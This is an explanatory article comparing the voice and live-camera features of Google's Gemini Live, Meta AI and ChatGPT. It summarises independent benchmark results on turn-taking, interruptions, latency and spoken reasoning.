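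In August 2025, Google announced visual pointers for Gemini Live, which are marks on the camera picture that show which object the assistant means. Google's help page, *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, doesn't mention them. It does describe Guided Vision, which gives spoken cues to help someone read a small label or understand what is around them. This could help blind users, who have trouble aiming phone cameras. Meta has not announced anything similar for the phone.

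Screen sharing is the clearest difference in the table. Someone who can't find a phone setting can show Gemini Live the settings page, ask which option to tap, and keep talking as they move to the next page. In Meta AI, they would have to upload a screenshot of each page. In September, Shabanov reported that Meta was preparing to let Muse view a user's screen continuously, but that feature is for the other app.

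Google's help page also warns that muting Gemini Live turns off the microphone, but the phone keeps sending the camera picture or the shared screen. To stop that too, the user has to put the conversation on hold. The camera comes back on automatically when the conversation resumes, but screen sharing does not.

### What independent tests measured

Researchers have tested Google's and OpenAI's spoken assistants in several ways. *Full-Duplex-Bench*, one of the best-known tests, measures timing. Its first version plays recorded speech to a model and checks whether it stays quiet when the user merely pauses, answers when the user has finished, and responds when the user interrupts. According to *An LLM Is All You Need*, one run uses 353 pauses, 119 finished turns, 200 interruptions, and 55 clips for testing the model's own "uh-huhs".

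An early Gemini Live model, from the 2.0 series, started talking during 25.5% of the pauses in one set of recordings and 31.0% in another. When the user had finished, it took its turn only 65.5% of the time. It began answering after an average of 1.30 seconds. It responded to 89.1% of interruptions, and an AI judge rated the relevance of those responses at 3.38 out of 5.

*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), which presents a competing model, collected these figures from the benchmark's public results. Its model beat Gemini Live 2.0 on every measure listed, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime beat both at waiting through pauses and taking its turn. But Google has replaced the 2.0 model several times since.

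Meta has said little about pauses. The Bridge Chronicle wrote in May that people could speak to Meta AI "with human-like pauses", but nobody appears to have measured how often the assistant interrupts during a pause.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) is closer to everyday use than the earlier versions of the benchmark. People speak with natural hesitations and corrections, and the assistant has to use software tools to complete their requests. The last column below shows how often the assistant started speaking before the user had finished.

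| System | Tasks completed | Scenarios answered | Spoke too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 19.2% |
| Chain of separate programs | 45% | 100% | 33.0% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 96% | 47.9% |

GPT-Realtime came first overall, but Gemini lost many of its points because it didn't respond in 22 of the 100 scenarios. Assuming the silences were scored as failures, Gemini completed 54 of the 78 tasks it responded to, or 69%, while GPT-Realtime completed 60 of 96, or 63%. Gemini may have gone silent on the harder requests, which would inflate its 69%. Either way, a user who gets no answer has to repeat the question.

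*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) explains why the last two columns have to be read together. An assistant can avoid interrupting people by waiting longer, but then it may miss its turn. The chain answered every time but talked over people in a third of cases. The paper's own model, Gander, answered in all 100 scenarios and spoke too soon in only 8.0% of turns, so the commercial products could improve on both measures.

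Gemini Live 3.1 was also the fastest system in the test, with an average delay of 4.25 seconds, compared with 6.65 for Grok and 10.12 for the chain. Google gives a much shorter delay of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, but that is a different model, and the benchmark's tasks require tools, which add to the wait. Google's figure is probably a better guide to casual conversation than to tasks such as booking a table.

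Meta's 870 milliseconds for Muse Realtime Voice and its avatar is not directly comparable with either figure, because it includes the avatar's video and the two companies may start timing at different points.

*Instruct-FD* (2026) tests whether a model follows instructions about when to speak. It simulates an interruption by playing the user's voice three seconds after the model starts talking. The researchers tested Gemini Live and five other systems but left out GPT-Realtime because its programming interface relies on an explicit signal from the user to mark an interruption. An app built on GPT-Realtime can send that signal itself. How well a product handles interruptions may therefore depend as much on the app as on the model, so a model's good score doesn't guarantee a good experience in every app that uses it.

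Other tests focus on reasoning from speech. Artificial Analysis uses Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 cleanly recorded reasoning questions. OpenAI reports that its score on this set rose from 65.6% with a December 2024 model to 82.8% with GPT-Realtime in August 2025. Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge adds the interruptions and hesitations of real conversation and requires the model to keep following instructions over many turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored only 36.1% on it with reasoning switched on, according to the newsletter article *Google Unveils Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. The test is designed to be difficult, so a low score is expected, and because Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, a test from a neutral organisation would be better evidence against a Google model.

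Google reports that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on Tau Voice V2, a benchmark of task completion. McNeal describes this as about a 14% improvement on the previous model. Google chose to publish this result, which was only days old in early December.

None of the results described here include Voice Conversations, Live AI or Muse Realtime Voice. Researchers usually connect to a model through a programming interface to play it hundreds of identical recordings, and Meta does not appear to have offered one for its assistant's voice mode. They could instead play recordings to a phone running the Meta AI app, but that is slow, and room noise would affect the results. Without a test that includes Meta's voice mode, there is no good evidence on whether Meta AI or Gemini Live is better at conversation.

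### Was Meta catching up?

Google had offered live camera conversations on phones for 13 months when Meta announced its own without giving a release date. Google was also well ahead on screen sharing and Indian languages. The gap in ordinary spoken conversation was much smaller, since people could already interrupt both assistants in 2024.

ChatGPT had live video on phones before either Gemini Live or Meta AI. Digital Camera World's *Cellphones and smart glasses can now apply AI to what you see* reported that OpenAI gave subscribers live video and screen sharing in ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024, within days of Meta's first release of Live AI on glasses.

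Google had to catch up with Meta on glasses. Early testers of Meta's glasses could hold a conversation about what they saw roughly three months before the first Gemini Live users could do so with a phone. Gemini Live is now on Samsung's glasses, two years later. Meta already knew how to build a live camera assistant in May 2026, so its phone version extended an existing product rather than copying one from scratch.

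The gap between the two phone apps has probably widened since May. Google has released three more models for Gemini Live, while Meta has put its newest voice technology into Muse. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) also mentions proactive video, which presumably lets an assistant comment on what it sees without being asked. Google offers it only to developers so far, and live assistants have been bad at judging when to speak.

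Meta's reach, supposedly its main advantage, was weaker for voice than it looks. Billions of people use WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, but Meta announced Voice Conversations for the separate Meta AI app. Google also has a large audience on Android, where people can start Gemini Live by saying "Hey Google, let's talk Live" and keep talking while they use other apps. Joshi reports that 63% of Gemini users talk to it out loud, though that could include people who dictate a single question and read the answer. Meta has given no figure for its own assistant.

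Meta's social apps give it material that Google can't easily match. Zuckerberg named "social content" among Muse Spark's strengths in a statement quoted by Roche, and Meta AI can bring up Reels during a spoken conversation. For someone choosing a neighbourhood in Lisbon, recent videos and posts by people who live there may be more useful than a guidebook. The videos and posts are less reliable for opening hours, and some creators are paid to recommend what they show.

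Gemini Live can use information from a user's own Google account, if the user has connected the relevant services, to find the name of a restaurant from last summer's trip or turn the dates in a school newsletter into calendar events. According to Google's help page, its memory of past chats is available only in English in the United States. Meta announced no way for the voice assistant in the Meta AI app to search a user's email or calendar, so someone on the way to the airport could ask Gemini Live when their flight leaves, but would have to give Meta AI the flight number first.
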